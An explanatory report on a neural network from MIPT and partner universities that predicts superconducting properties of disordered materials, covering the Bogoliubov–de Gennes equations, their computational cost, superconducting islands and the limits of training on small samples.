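# The MIPT neural network for predicting the properties of superconductors with defects

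## What was reported in March 2026 and what a reader needs to know first

The MIPT neural network is a machine-learning program that predicts how superconductivity varies from place to place in a material with defects. A superconductor is a material that carries electric current without resistance when cold enough. Physicists from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), HSE University and the nuclear research university MEPhI trained the network on calculations for small square samples, 24 atoms on a side (576 atoms). In March 2026 they reported that it could predict the properties of samples more than 100 atoms on a side (over 10,000 atoms).

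### The announcement and the paper

The news site www1.ru published a brief story about the network on 3 March 2026, crediting it to MIPT's Center for Scientific Communication. Physicists calculate the behaviour of particles inside a superconductor with the Bogoliubov–de Gennes equations, which the next section explains. Solving them takes so much computing that studies usually cover no more than a few hundred atoms, which makes it hard to study real materials, where defects lie at random. According to www1.ru, the network lets researchers see how "islands" of superconductivity form, how they interact and when the material loses its conductive properties.

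The limit of a few hundred atoms depends on the method used to solve the equations. Matthias Stosiek's *Disordered thin-film superconductors* describes a solver that uses a different technique, the kernel polynomial method, and can handle disordered films large enough to address questions that smaller samples had left open. The network therefore has to be compared with better solvers as well as with the slow standard calculation.

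The www1.ru headline, "Artificial Intelligence to Find Superconductors", overstates the story, which doesn't describe a search for new materials. The researchers say the technique could later speed up such a search. The site also reports that the network makes predictions "in seconds". That can only be the time a trained network needs for one prediction, since someone has to calculate the training examples beforehand.

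The story gives no error figures and names neither a researcher nor a journal. The paper behind it is probably one by Neverov, Lukyanov, Krasavin and Vagov in *Physical Review B*, a long-established journal for the physics of solids (volume 113, article 024515). The journal's numbering places that article in January 2026, some weeks before the announcement. The evidence for this match is circumstantial but decent. Neverov, Lukyanov and Krasavin were publishing together by 2019, according to Math-Net.Ru's page *Neverov, Vyacheslav Dmitrievich*. The publication list on MEPhI's page *Neverov V.D.* also covers the two subjects that the network combines, with a 2024 article on the Bogoliubov–de Gennes approach and several articles from 2022 to 2025 on how the arrangement of defects affects superconductivity. But www1.ru gives no reference to confirm the match, so this report takes the figures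 of 24×24 and 100×100 from the announcement alone.

Vyacheslav Neverov's name comes first on the *Physical Review B* paper, which in physics usually means he did most of the work. MEPhI lists him as an assistant in its Department of Solid-State Physics and Nanosystems and an engineer in its Institute of Laser and Plasma Technologies, and says he has worked there since 2017. It lists no post at MIPT. He has also been a postgraduate student and an intern at a research centre at HSE, according to HSE University's *The Intern of the Center, Postgraduate Student Vyacheslav Neverov, Made a Presentation*. HSE University's *Intern Researchers of the Center Contribute to Innovative Scientific Work* (2022) describes how he and Alexander Lukyanov earlier made microscopic calculations of superconductivity hundreds of times faster by running them on supercomputers built from video cards. Those calculations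 still had to be done from scratch for every new sample, a step that a trained network skips.

### Resistance and pairs

In an ordinary wire, the electrons that carry the current keep colliding with vibrating atoms and with flaws in the crystal. These collisions turn some of the electrons' energy into heat, so the current dies away unless a battery keeps driving it. In a closed superconducting ring, a current can circulate for years without a battery. Hospitals rely on this for the magnet coils in MRI scanners. Nearly all superconductors work only below about −140 °C, according to an HSE University article on earlier joint research with MEPhI and MIPT. The temperature at which a material becomes superconducting is called its critical temperature.

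At that temperature, electrons form pairs, called Cooper pairs. Electrons repel each other, but in conventional superconductors the crystal supplies an attraction. A passing electron pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards its path. The atoms are heavy and slow to spring back, so the patch of extra positive charge draws in a second electron. In other superconductors, especially the copper-based cuprates, physicists still argue about where the attraction comes from. The two electrons in a Cooper pair are usually far enough apart that a great many other pairs occupy the space between them.

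The pairs also share a single quantum state, which protects the current. A flaw in the crystal can slow a single electron, but to slow a pair it would have to break the pair or disturb the common motion of all the pairs. At low temperature and moderate current, ordinary collisions do not supply enough energy to do either.

### The order parameter and its phase

Physicists describe the strength of the pairing with a quantity called the order parameter. A single value is enough for the simplest kind of perfect, uniform crystal. Defects make the pairing vary from place to place, so the theory needs a value for each place. Models of such materials put the electrons on a lattice of points called sites, which are described as atoms in the press reports. The order parameter at site i is written Δ_i.

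Each Δ_i is a complex number, and it helps to picture it as the hand of a clock, with a length and a direction. The length, |Δ_i|, is the local strength of pairing, and it is zero where there is no pairing. The direction is an angle, θ_i, called the phase. A phase means nothing by itself. Differences between phases do mean something, because they go with the flow of current. For two superconducting regions joined by a weak link, the simplest form of the relation is

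I = I_c sin(θ_1 − θ_2),

where I is the current that crosses the link with no voltage to push it, and I_c is the largest such current that the link can carry. If the two phases are equal, no current flows. A steady difference between them gives a steady current. But if the phases drift at random relative to each other, the sine is positive as often as negative and the current averages out to nothing.

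So a material can have strong pairing in many places and still have resistance. To lose its resistance, it also needs phase coherence, meaning that the phases stay aligned from one end of the sample to the other. Even an accurate map of |Δ_i| is not enough to establish phase coherence.

### The coherence length

One more quantity matters a good deal for a network that learns from small samples. Suppose that something weakens the pairing at one site. The sites around it feel the effect too, and the order parameter recovers only gradually with distance. The distance over which it responds to a local change is the coherence length. In a clean metal at low temperature the standard theory gives it as

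ξ_0 = ħv / (π|Δ|),

where v is the speed of the electrons that carry the current and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The stronger the pairing, the shorter the coherence length. Defects shorten it as well, by scattering the electrons.

Coherence length varies widely between materials. It is about 1,600 nanometres in clean aluminium, about 40 in niobium, and 1 or 2 within the copper-oxide layers of cuprates. If atoms are a third of a nanometre apart, as is typical in a metal, a row of 24 measures about 8 nanometres. A 24×24 sample of clean niobium would therefore be much narrower than its coherence length. Samples of this size make sense only for superconductors with a short coherence length, and theorists who work with small lattices commonly choose an attraction strong enough to produce one. This is reasonable in a model, but it means that a sample of "24×24 atoms" does not represent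 a tiny chip of a familiar metal.

### What counts as a defect

A defect is anything that interrupts the regular repetition of a crystal, such as a missing atom, a foreign atom, or an atom out of place. The model gives each site a site energy, V_i, and represents defects as differences in V_i between sites. Electrons tend to gather where V_i is low. The model crystal is perfect if V_i is the same at every site and disordered if it varies.

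A computer usually draws the values at random. One complete set of draws is called a disorder realization, and two realizations with the same average amount of disorder can look quite different in detail. In a perfect crystal every site is the same, so the solution for one site applies to all of them. Disorder removes this repetition, which makes the calculations much heavier, and Stosiek gives this as the reason such systems are hard to model. Disorder can also help superconductivity by raising the critical temperature, an effect Stosiek describes as a hallmark of disordered thin films.

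The calculation starts from a map of V_i and produces a map of Δ_i. The network is meant to predict the superconducting properties from the defects without this calculation.

### Training on calculated examples

A neural network is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers. To train one, researchers feed in an example whose answer they know, measure how far the output is from that answer, and use an algorithm to adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. For a network that recognises photographs, people supply the answers by labelling the pictures, but in work on superconductors the answers can come from a calculation.

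Hložný, Haniš and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning protocol to identify pairing symmetries via quasiparticle interference imaging*, give an example that also uses the Bogoliubov–de Gennes equations. When electrons scatter off an impurity, they form a pattern of standing waves that carries information about the pairing. The team calculated such patterns for a single layer of niobium diselenide and trained a network on about 5,000 of them to identify the type of pairing from the image. They set aside about 250 more images for tuning and another 250 for the final test. A network can do well on examples it has in effect memorised, so only its errors on unseen ones show whether it has learned a general rule. Microscopes can record such patterns on real surfaces, but all the images in this data set were calculated.

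A surrogate model is a fast learned function that replaces a slow calculation. *Neural Network Solver for Small Quantum Clusters* (2020) describes a network that predicts the spectrum of a small quantum system from its energies. Standard numerical methods can also calculate the spectrum, and on 1,000 test samples the network's predictions agreed with them very well, with no exceptional outlier. Yet the paper notes that the network may offer no obvious benefit for a simple problem, because training it requires a large pool of calculated samples. If training takes N calculations, the network saves time only when it replaces more than about N others of the same kind.

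Much of the MIPT network's appeal is that it learns from small samples, which take little computing time to calculate, and replaces calculations for large samples, which each take far more. After comparatively few predictions, it could save more computing time than was used to build it, provided that the predictions are right.

### Why a prediction is not a measurement

"Right" here means in agreement with the equations. According to www1.ru, the training data came from "accurate calculations", where "accurate" refers to how well the computer solved the equations for a model lattice, not how well the equations describe a real film or wire. The equations rest on a mean-field approximation, which replaces the interaction between electrons with its average effect. A network that reproduced their solutions perfectly would also reproduce the errors of that approximation, and more training examples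 of the same kind would not correct them.

One partial remedy is to test a network against a different kind of calculation. In *Predicting parameters of a model cuprate superconductor using machine learning*, Ulitko, Yasinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained a network on mean-field results and then tested it on data from Monte Carlo simulations, which randomly sample a system's possible states. This is a harder test than using more mean-field data, but it still compares one calculation with another.

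Testing predictions on a real material takes laboratory work. *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery* (2025) lists who did each part of the work: one researcher calculated the training database, another built and trained the model, and two more made samples and measured whether they superconducted. The announcement of the MIPT network makes a claim about the behaviour of a theoretical model of a superconductor, and mentions calculation and training but no samples or measurements.

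Even within the model, the claim is ambitious because the network has to work on samples larger than any in its training set. Saraceni, Cantori and Pilati (2020), in *Scalable neural networks for the efficient learning of disordered quantum systems*, describe an earlier network that accepts systems of any size. It extrapolated beyond the sizes in its training set and accurately reproduced the results of leading Monte Carlo simulations. But it predicted only each system's lowest possible energy, and when forces are short-ranged, the energy of a large system is roughly the sum of contributions from its parts. Zero resistance instead depends on whether superconducting regions link up across the whole sample, and a square of 24 by 24 atoms may be too small to show how they do. The question is therefore when small solved samples can stand in for large unsolved ones.

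## The equations the network learns to solve, and why they are slow

The Bogoliubov–de Gennes (BdG) equations are slow to solve for a disordered sample because they involve every site at once and a computer has to solve them repeatedly to reach a single answer.

www1.ru names the equations but doesn't describe the model of a material that the team put into them. Earlier papers by Neverov and his co-authors leave little doubt about it. They use the attractive Hubbard model, a standard lattice model of electrons that attract each other. So do Ghosal, Randeria and Trivedi, in *Inhomogeneous Pairing in Highly Disordered s-wave Superconductors*, who set out the whole calculation in detail.

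### The lattice model, term by term

The model is a square grid of sites, and each site has room for two electrons, one with spin up and one with spin down. Physicists describe such a model with a Hamiltonian, an expression that adds up every contribution to the energy:

H = −t Σ (c†_iσ c_jσ + c†_jσ c_iσ) + Σ (V_i − μ) n_iσ − U Σ n_i↑ n_i↓

Here c_iσ removes an electron with spin σ from site i, c†_iσ adds one there, and n_iσ counts the electrons with that spin on the site (0 or 1). The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring sites and the other two run over all sites.

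The first term lets electrons move. Read from right to left, c†_iσ c_jσ takes an electron off site j and puts it on the neighbouring site i. The hopping t sets how easily electrons make that jump, and theorists usually measure every other energy in units of t. On a perfect grid, hopping alone gives the electrons energies between −4t and 4t, a useful scale for judging the other numbers.

The second term contains the site energies V_i, which represent the disorder, and the chemical potential μ, a single number for the whole sample. Raising μ increases the number of electrons in the sample.

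The third term, the attraction, lowers the energy by U only when two electrons share a site. This is a drastic simplification, since the real attraction in a conventional superconductor works through the motion of the atoms and reaches beyond a single site. The model also leaves out the long-range electrical repulsion between electrons. Ghosal and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that one should first understand the simplest model with both pairing and disorder.

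The papers from Neverov's group use the same ingredients but write g instead of U. In *The Impact of Short-Range (Gaussian) Disorder Correlations on Superconducting Characteristics*, Neverov, Lukyanov and colleagues (2024) used a 24×24 grid, the same size as the network's training samples, with g = t and an average of 0.875 electrons per site. Ghosal and colleagues also worked mostly with 24×24 grids and 0.875 electrons per site, at U = 1.5t. Both teams joined opposite edges of the grid, so an electron leaving on the right comes back on the left and no site lies at a boundary.

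Neverov, Lukyanov, Krasavin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring disorder correlations in superconducting systems*, choose 0.875 electrons per site to avoid a spike in the number of states available to the electrons. The spike occurs on this grid at exactly one electron per site, and they call it an artefact of the two-dimensional model.

The papers differ more in how they model disorder. Ghosal and colleagues drew each V_i independently from the range −V to V. The group's 24×24 study used random values that are similar at nearby sites. In *Localization in materials with several conducting bands* (2025), Neverov, Lukyanov and colleagues modelled two coupled sets of electrons, giving every impurity site the same energy V and every other site zero. The announcement of the network mentions only randomly distributed defects, which could mean any of these.

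The 2025 paper points out that a site described as an "atom" can represent either a real atom or a point on a grid laid over a continuous material. The grid must be fine enough to resolve the coherence length. The width of a 24×24 sample in nanometres therefore depends on what a site represents.

### From interacting electrons to one matrix

In practice, this model cannot be solved exactly for a disordered sample of any useful size. Each site has four possible states: empty, occupied by one electron of either spin, or occupied by both. A 24×24 grid therefore has 4^576, or about 10^347, possible configurations, and a quantum state can combine all of them. The difficulty comes from the attraction, because its effect on one electron depends on where the others are. Hopping and site energies are easy to handle because they act on one electron at a time.

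The mean-field approximation removes this dependence. Write A_i = c_i↓ c_i↑ for the operation that takes a pair of electrons off site i. The product n_i↑ n_i↓ is then equal to A†_i A_i. Now split A_i into its average and its deviation from the average:

A_i = ⟨A_i⟩ + δA_i

Multiplying out A†_i A_i gives the averages multiplied together, two terms with one deviation each, and one term with a product of two deviations. The approximation drops that last term, and with it the fluctuations. What remains of the attraction at site i is

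Δ_i A†_i + Δ_i∗ A_i + a constant, where Δ_i = −U⟨A_i⟩

and the star marks the complex conjugate, the same number with its phase reversed. This is where the order parameter comes from: it is the average pairing at a site multiplied by the strength of the attraction. One of the two terms adds a pair to the site and the other takes a pair away, so the number of electrons is no longer exactly fixed. The theory controls only the average number, through μ.

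The attraction has a second average effect, which physicists call the Hartree shift. If site i holds n_i electrons on average, counting both spins, the attraction lowers its energy by Un_i/2. A site with low V_i collects electrons, and the shift then lowers its energy further. Neverov and colleagues warn in their 24×24 study that calculations must include this shift when the disorder is strong.

After these replacements each electron responds only to averages, and the problem separates into independent waves. Each wave is partly an electron and partly a hole, meaning a missing electron. Let u_n(i) be the electron part of wave number n at site i, and v_n(i) the hole part. The BdG equations are

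Σ_j h_ij u_n(j) + Δ_i v_n(i) = E_n u_n(i)

Δ_i∗ u_n(i) − Σ_j h_ij∗ v_n(j) = E_n v_n(i)

where h_ij is −t if i and j are neighbours, V_i − μ − Un_i/2 if they are the same site, and zero otherwise. E_n is the energy it takes to excite the wave. If Δ_i were zero everywhere, the two lines would have nothing to do with each other, and the solutions would be ordinary electrons and ordinary holes. The order parameter mixes them.

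For a sample of N sites, stacking all the u values on top of all the v values turns the two lines into one matrix equation with 2N rows and 2N columns. A matrix of this size has 2N solutions. Here they come in pairs with energies E and −E, and the two members of a pair carry the same information, so the theory keeps only the positive energies. The order parameter follows from those:

Δ_i = U Σ_n u_n(i) v_n∗(i) [1 − 2f(E_n)]

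The function f(E) = 1/(e^(E/T) + 1), with the temperature T in units of energy, is the probability that heat has excited a wave of energy E. At zero temperature f is zero and the bracket equals one, which gives the version Ghosal and colleagues use. In a hot sample f is close to one half for every wave, so the bracket is close to zero and the pairing is gone. The group includes the bracket in its 2025 paper because the calculations there cover superconductivity up to the critical temperature.

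### The self-consistency loop

The last formula is circular. Writing down the matrix requires Δ_i, and calculating Δ_i requires the solutions of the matrix. Ghosal and colleagues deal with this in the usual way, by guessing and correcting:

1. Guess Δ_i and n_i at every site.
2. Build the matrix and find its energies E_n and its waves u_n and v_n. Mathematicians call this step diagonalization, and standard software libraries do it.
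3. Calculate new values of Δ_i and n_i from the waves, and adjust μ to keep the average number of electrons per site at the chosen value.
4. Compare the new values with the old ones. If they differ at any site by more than a small tolerance, go back to step 2 with the new values.

When the values stop changing, they form a self-consistent solution, meaning that the equations return the same values that were put into them. Ghosal and colleagues checked that different first guesses led to the same solution. This is reassuring for machine learning, because training a network to return one map of Δ_i for each map of V_i requires a single correct answer. The researchers also compared their solution with one in which they forced Δ to be the same at every site, and theirs always had the lower energy.

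Rotating the phase of every Δ_i by the same angle gives another solution with the same physics. Without a magnetic field, one can use this freedom to make every Δ_i real, so the loop produces a map of pairing strengths with no phase differences.

A magnetic field makes the calculation longer. In his thesis, *Spatially Inhomogeneous Superconductivity in Disordered and Intertype Materials* (title translated from Russian), Neverov (2024) puts a second loop around the first. After solving the BdG equations, the program calculates the currents in the sample and the magnetic field they produce, adds this to the outside field, and starts again. The announcement of the network doesn't mention magnetic fields, so the single loop is probably the relevant one.

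### A one-site example

The loop is easy to follow on a single site. A real isolated site can't superconduct, but the arithmetic works the same way. Take zero temperature, leave out the hopping and the Hartree shift, and let ξ = V − μ be the site energy measured from the chemical potential. The BdG equations shrink to

ξu + Δv = Eu

Δu − ξv = Ev

The positive energy is E = √(ξ² + Δ²), and for that solution uv = Δ/(2E). One pass through the loop therefore turns the old Δ into

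new Δ = UΔ / (2√(ξ² + Δ²))

For a self-consistent solution the new value must equal the old one. Either Δ is zero, or the square root equals U/2, which gives

Δ = √(U²/4 − ξ²)

With U = 2 and ξ = 0.6, the answer is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. From a starting guess of 1, the first four passes give 0.857, 0.819, 0.807 and 0.802, and near the end each pass removes about 64% of the remaining error. A guess of exactly zero would stay at zero, so the loop has to start from a nonzero guess to find any pairing.

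Pairing in this theory needs a site that is neither definitely empty nor definitely full. The number of electrons on the site at zero temperature is 2v², which is 0.4 for ξ = 0.6 and 0 for ξ = 1. The formula therefore gives Δ = 0 at ξ = 1, since an empty site has no electrons to pair. At ξ = −1 the site holds two electrons, and pairing vanishes again because there is no room for another pair to move in.

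The loop in this example slows down where pairing is weak. Suppose the program stops once Δ changes by less than 0.1% in a pass. At ξ = 0.6 it stops after 6 passes. At ξ = 0.9 it stops after 22, with Δ still 0.4% too high because many small steps in the same direction remain. At ξ = 1, Δ after n passes is exactly 1/√(n + 1), so it takes 99 passes to fall to 0.1. The program stops after about 500 passes with Δ near 0.045, although the correct value is zero.

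These counts don't carry over to a full sample, where hopping links the sites, but full samples show a similar pattern. Ghosal and colleagues found that the number of passes grows with disorder. Stosiek, Lang and Evers (2019), in *Self-consistent-field ensembles of disordered Hamiltonians*, stop only when the change at every site has fallen below a tolerance, typically between 0.1% and 3%. In a typical sample with moderate disorder, the average change at the strictest tolerance was down to 0.014% per pass when the calculation stopped, so most sites had settled long before the slowest ones.

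Simple repetition sometimes isn't enough to reach self-consistency. *Spatial Inhomogeneities in Disordered d-Wave Superconductors* deals with the pairing found in cuprates, where the order parameter changes sign with direction. Its calculations converged only with the Broyden method, which uses the results of earlier passes to choose a better next guess.

The press report's phrase "accurate calculations" needs qualifying, because the training examples are approximate solutions, accurate to a tolerance the announcement doesn't give. If the one-site example is any guide, their relative errors are largest where the pairing has almost disappeared.

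### The cost of one pass

Step 2 of the loop takes nearly all the time. Most entries in the matrix are zero. However large the sample, each row has at most six nonzero entries: four for the neighbouring sites, one for the site's own energy and one for Δ_i. But the waves can spread over many sites, and full diagonalization calculates every wave. Stosiek and colleagues report that the amount of computation is proportional to the cube of the matrix size, and therefore of the number of sites.

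| Grid | Sites | Rows in the matrix | Cost of one pass (24×24 = 1) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24 | 576 | 1,152 | 1 | Neverov and colleagues, 2024 |
| 36×36 | 1,296 | 2,592 | 11 | Largest grid of Ghosal and colleagues |
| 50×50 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 82 | Neverov and colleagues, 2024 |
| 100×100 | 10,000 | 20,000 | about 5,200 | Size in the 2026 announcement |

The last figure is (10,000/576)³. Doubling the side of a square sample gives it four times as many sites, so each pass takes 64 times as much computation. Memory use grows more slowly, but at eight bytes per number, the small matrix takes about 11 megabytes and the large one 3.2 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed to store the waves.

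Faster hardware allows only modestly larger systems. The group's earlier use of video cards made its calculations hundreds of times faster. But because computing time grows with the cube of the number of sites, a computer 300 times as fast can handle only about 6.7 times as many sites in the same time, which increases the side of the square from 24 sites to about 62.

The same growth explains why these studies stay in two dimensions. A cube with 24 sites along each edge has 13,824 sites, more than the 100×100 square. In *Exploring disorder correlations in superconducting systems*, Neverov and colleagues say they used a two-dimensional grid because of computing limits, and they hope the results will serve as a qualitative guide to three-dimensional materials.

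The table also shows that the press report's "few hundred atoms" fairly describes many published studies but not the most that full diagonalization can handle. Stosiek and colleagues list earlier fully self-consistent BdG studies of disordered two-dimensional samples on grids of 12 to 38 sites on a side, or 144 to 1,444 sites in all. The group itself had reached 2,500. Going from 2,500 sites to 10,000 is still a big jump, requiring 64 times as much computation per pass.

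### Many passes and many samples

One random arrangement of defects, called a disorder realization, may be unusual, so researchers solve the equations for many realizations and average the results. Each solution takes repeated passes, so the total computing time scales with the number of passes multiplied by the number of realizations.

The number of disorder realizations used for averaging varies widely. Ghosal and colleagues averaged over 12 to 15 at each strength of disorder, and *Role of Spatial Amplitude Fluctuations in Highly Disordered s-Wave Superconductors* reports 16 to 20. Neverov's group used 20 for its 24×24 grids. The thesis used 40 on a 40×40 grid for each degree of correlation in the disorder, and the study with 50×50 grids used 100. Stosiek and colleagues say that a proper average typically takes hundreds. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the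 number of independent samples, so halving it takes four times as many. The older studies would probably have benefited from more samples, and computing time is the obvious reason they didn't use them.

As an illustration, if one pass for a 24×24 sample takes one second, a solution takes 50 passes, and an average takes 20 realizations, the whole calculation takes 17 minutes. For 100×100 samples, one pass would take almost an hour and a half, one solution three days, and the average two months. Comparing ten strengths of disorder would then take about 20 months on the same machine. Researchers can shorten the wait by running each realization on its own computer, but they can't split up the passes so easily, because each one starts from the result of the one before.

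The cubic growth comes from full diagonalization, not from the BdG equations themselves. *N-independent Localized Krylov Bogoliubov-de Gennes Method* (Nagai, 2020) describes a solver whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of sites. If full diagonalization is used, though, there is a strong case for training on small samples. If both sizes need the same number of passes, the computing time for one 100×100 sample would be enough to solve about 5,200 samples of 24×24. Together those contain about three million sites, each with a known V_i and a known Δ_i, compared with 10,000 in the single large sample. But none of the 5,200 contains a superconducting region, or a gap between two regions, more than 24 sites across.

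## How defects break superconductivity into islands, and why small samples mislead

The limit of 24 sites matters more when disorder is strong. Pairing then survives only in separate patches, and a small sample has room for very few of them. With weak disorder, the order parameter is nearly the same everywhere, so a small sample represents a larger one well.

### Why weak disorder changes so little

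In 1959 the physicist Philip Anderson explained why a conventional superconductor full of impurities has almost the same critical temperature as a pure one. His argument, now known as Anderson's theorem, assumes that the order parameter has the same sign in every direction, which rules out the cuprates. It also assumes that the defects are nonmagnetic and weak enough that electron waves still spread through the whole sample, and that the order parameter is the same at every site.

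In a perfect crystal, a Cooper pair joins two electron waves that travel in opposite directions with opposite spins. Defects scatter these waves, but electrons can still pair, as Anderson explained using the disordered sample's own waves of definite energy, φ_α. These waves look irregular because they already take every defect into account. Reversing one of them in time, including its spin, gives another wave with exactly the same energy, and electrons can pair in these two waves. Magnetic impurities make the two energies differ because they act differently on the two spins.

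Ghosal and colleagues put the argument in a form that also shows where it fails. The pairing strength of wave α is

Δ_α = U Σ_β M_αβ Δ_β / (2E_β), where M_αβ = Σ_i |φ_α(i)|² |φ_β(i)|²

Here E_β = √(ξ_β² + Δ_β²), and ξ_β is the energy of wave β measured from the chemical potential. M_αβ measures how much two waves overlap in space. If every wave spreads evenly over all N sites, each |φ(i)|² is 1/N, and M_αβ is 1/N for every pair of waves. All the Δ_α are then equal and cancel:

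1 = (U/N) Σ_β 1/(2E_β)

The positions of the defects no longer appear, only the energies. Disorder can therefore change the critical temperature only through the density of states, the number of waves available per unit of energy near the chemical potential. *Superconductivity and Localization*, a review by the physicist M. V. Sadovskii, describes such changes as usually relatively small.

For a weak attraction U, the critical temperature is proportional to exp(−1/(νU)), where ν is the density of states per site, so even small changes in ν have some effect. With νU = 0.3, a 1% drop in ν lowers the critical temperature by about 3%.

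As disorder grows, the first assumption to fail is that the order parameter is uniform. Sadovskii writes that practically all papers on disordered superconductors used a simple average that leads to a uniform order parameter. Zhitomirsky and Walker (1998), in *Effect of spatial variations of superconducting gap*, calculated a correction for the unevenness around individual impurities. In a conventional superconductor this unevenness extends only a very short distance from each impurity, and a small number of nonmagnetic impurities can even raise the critical temperature. Strong disorder is more damaging because it confines many electron waves to small regions, an effect called localization, so some waves overlap strongly and others hardly at all. M_αβ then differs between pairs of waves, and the electron pairing varies from place to place.

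### How islands form

Ghosal, Randeria and Trivedi found what replaces the uniform state by solving the BdG equations without assuming uniformity. Their first paper, *Role of Spatial Amplitude Fluctuations in Highly Disordered s-Wave Superconductors* (1998), used samples of only 12×12 sites, with a few checks at 24×24, and focused on strong attractions of 2t and 4t. The 2001 paper used 24×24 sites and a weaker attraction of 1.5t, which is closer to that of a conventional superconductor but gives a longer coherence length.

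Without disorder, the order parameter in the 2001 study was 0.153t at every site. When site energies were drawn from the range −0.1t to 0.1t, nearly all sites stayed close to this value, as Anderson's theorem assumes. With a range of about −t to t, the values varied widely, and at −2t to 2t many sites had almost no pairing. The remaining pairing was concentrated in superconducting islands, clusters of sites with a large order parameter surrounded by sites where it was close to zero.

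The researchers drew the energy of each site independently, so the disorder itself has no structure the size of an island. The electron density followed the site energies closely, and its correlations died out within a single site. The order parameter responds over a coherence length, so its correlations extended over several sites, which sets the size of the islands.

Islands form where the site energy, including the Hartree shift, lies close to the chemical potential. As in the one-site example, sites that are almost certainly full or empty have no pairing.

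As the disorder increased, the energy gap, which is the smallest energy E_n that can excite the sample, shrank at first and then grew again without closing. In a uniform superconductor of this type, the gap equals the order parameter, so one would expect it to close with so many sites near Δ_i = 0. Ghosal and colleagues mapped the lowest-energy excitations and found them on the islands, where breaking a pair takes energy. Excitations in the sea take even more energy, because they require putting an electron on a high-energy site or removing one from a low-energy site.

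Localization explains why the gap grows. If each wave occupies a region about ζ sites wide, it overlaps mainly with itself, M_αα is about 1/ζ², and the gap is

E_gap = U / (2ζ²)

Stronger disorder makes ζ smaller and the gap larger. At ζ = 1 the formula gives U/2, the same energy as in the one-site example. The gap therefore shows that electrons are paired, or stuck, but it is not evidence that the sample can carry a current without resistance.

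### From islands to an insulator

Current does depend on the superfluid stiffness, which measures how much energy it takes to twist the phase from one end of the sample to the other. If a small twist θ raises the energy by ½Dθ², the stiffness is D, up to a conventional factor. When D is zero, the sample has no phase coherence. In both papers, strong disorder cut the stiffness roughly a hundredfold.

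A row of ten links shows how a few weak spots can do this. Let a twist φ_k across link k cost ½J_kφ_k². The row settles into the arrangement with the lowest total energy, which puts most of the twist on the weakest links, and the stiffness of the whole row follows from

1/D = 1/J_1 + 1/J_2 + … + 1/J_10

Ten links in series with J = 1 give D = 0.1. If one of them drops to 0.01, the average J is still 0.90, but D falls to 0.009, about an eleventh of its earlier value. In two dimensions the current can go around one weak link, but it has to cross a sea that surrounds every island.

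Even so, the stiffness never reached zero in the BdG calculations, because the mean-field approximation keeps all the phases aligned in the lowest-energy state, however weak the links between islands. In reality the phases fluctuate. Adding a pair to a small island or removing one takes energy, which favours a fixed number of pairs on each island. In quantum mechanics, the more definite this number is, the less definite the island's phase. Coupling between islands counteracts this effect by letting pairs move freely between them, which aligns their phases.

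Ghosal and colleagues added this competition afterwards, in a simpler model that contains only phases. Fluctuations multiply the stiffness by a factor X, which satisfies

X = exp(−√(a/X))

where a grows as the islands become harder to charge and as the mean-field stiffness falls. Once a exceeds 4/e², or about 0.54, the only solution is X = 0. At an attraction of 1.5t this happened at V = 1.75t, with site energies between −1.75t and 1.75t. Beyond that point the model describes an insulator that still has an energy gap. Its electrons remain paired on the islands, but the pairs no longer move coherently across the sample.

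This change is the superconductor–insulator transition. In experiments on thin films, the critical temperature falls as disorder increases, and past a certain point the resistance rises on cooling instead of vanishing. Experimenters used to explain this by a loss of phase coherence between the grains in films made of separate metal grains, and by the disappearance of pairing in films that look uniform. The BdG results blur that distinction because islands much like grains appear even in a model whose disorder has no grains.

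The value of 1.75t is only an estimate, since the phase model gives every link the same strength and keeps the coherence length at its zero-disorder value. The model also makes X jump from 0.135 to zero at the transition, which the researchers regard as an artefact. Their estimate at U = 4t agreed reasonably well with quantum Monte Carlo simulations, which include the fluctuations. This test was not fully independent, because the 1998 paper had chosen the coherence length to match those simulations at zero disorder.

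So even if the MIPT network mapped the BdG order parameter perfectly at zero temperature, the map would not show the transition, because the mean-field stiffness stays above zero on both sides of it. To predict when a material "loses its conductive properties", as the announcement puts it, researchers would also need to calculate the stiffness and the phase fluctuations.

### Local and global critical temperatures

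Raising the temperature also destroys coherence across the sample before it destroys pairing everywhere. A disordered material has a local critical temperature, below which pairing appears somewhere, and a global one, below which current can cross the whole sample without resistance. Between the two, the material contains superconducting islands but still has resistance.

*Global critical temperature in inhomogeneous superconductors induced by multifractality* (2014) treats the global transition as percolation. Each region has its own critical temperature, and as the sample cools, more regions become superconducting until they form an unbroken path from one side to the other. In every case, the global critical temperature was well below the value for a uniform order parameter. After roughly allowing for phase fluctuations, the paper concludes that disorder could substantially raise the global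 critical temperature only in very weakly coupled materials such as aluminium.

One way Neverov's group has looked at to close the gap between the two temperatures is changing where the defects lie. In correlated disorder, nearby sites tend to have similar energies, so regions of high and low energy are wider than in random disorder. In *Spatial correlations in disorder*, Neverov, Lukyanov, Krasavin and colleagues (2025) found that correlations affect local and global superconductivity differently, and that the two critical temperatures become equal once the correlations are strong enough.

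In HSE University's *Scientists Discover How Correlated Disorder Boosts Superconductivity*, Alexei Vagov, one of the researchers, compares random defects to a crowd of people moving in all directions and correlated defects to the same crowd in a mass dance. The release says that with correlated defects, superconductivity appears throughout the two-dimensional model at once and at a higher temperature, but it gives no figure for the increase. Vagov suggests that controlling defects might lead to superconductors that work at room temperature. This is a hope for the future, since the temperatures at which superconductivity appears locally and throughout the material can be equal and still low.

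The other method leaves the islands in place and connects them through a second set of electrons. In the model Neverov and colleagues used for this, strong disorder affects only one set, or band, which has a high local critical temperature but breaks up into islands. The other band is clean and superconducts only weakly by itself. The model lets Cooper pairs, but not single electrons, move between the two bands. The nickname for the resulting effect, "quantum glue", comes from HSE University's *Physicists Propose New Mechanism to Enhance Superconductivity with 'Quantum Glue'*.

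The order parameter in the clean band turned out to have two parts:

Δ_2i = Δ_2⁽⁰⁾ + γΔ_1i

Here Δ_1i is the order parameter in the disordered band, and γ is the coupling between the bands divided by the attraction within the disordered band. The second part has the same island pattern as the disordered band. The first part, the "glue", is the same at every site, including those between islands, because electron waves in the clean band spread across the whole sample and respond to the average pairing in the other band. This explanation is close to Anderson's original reasoning.

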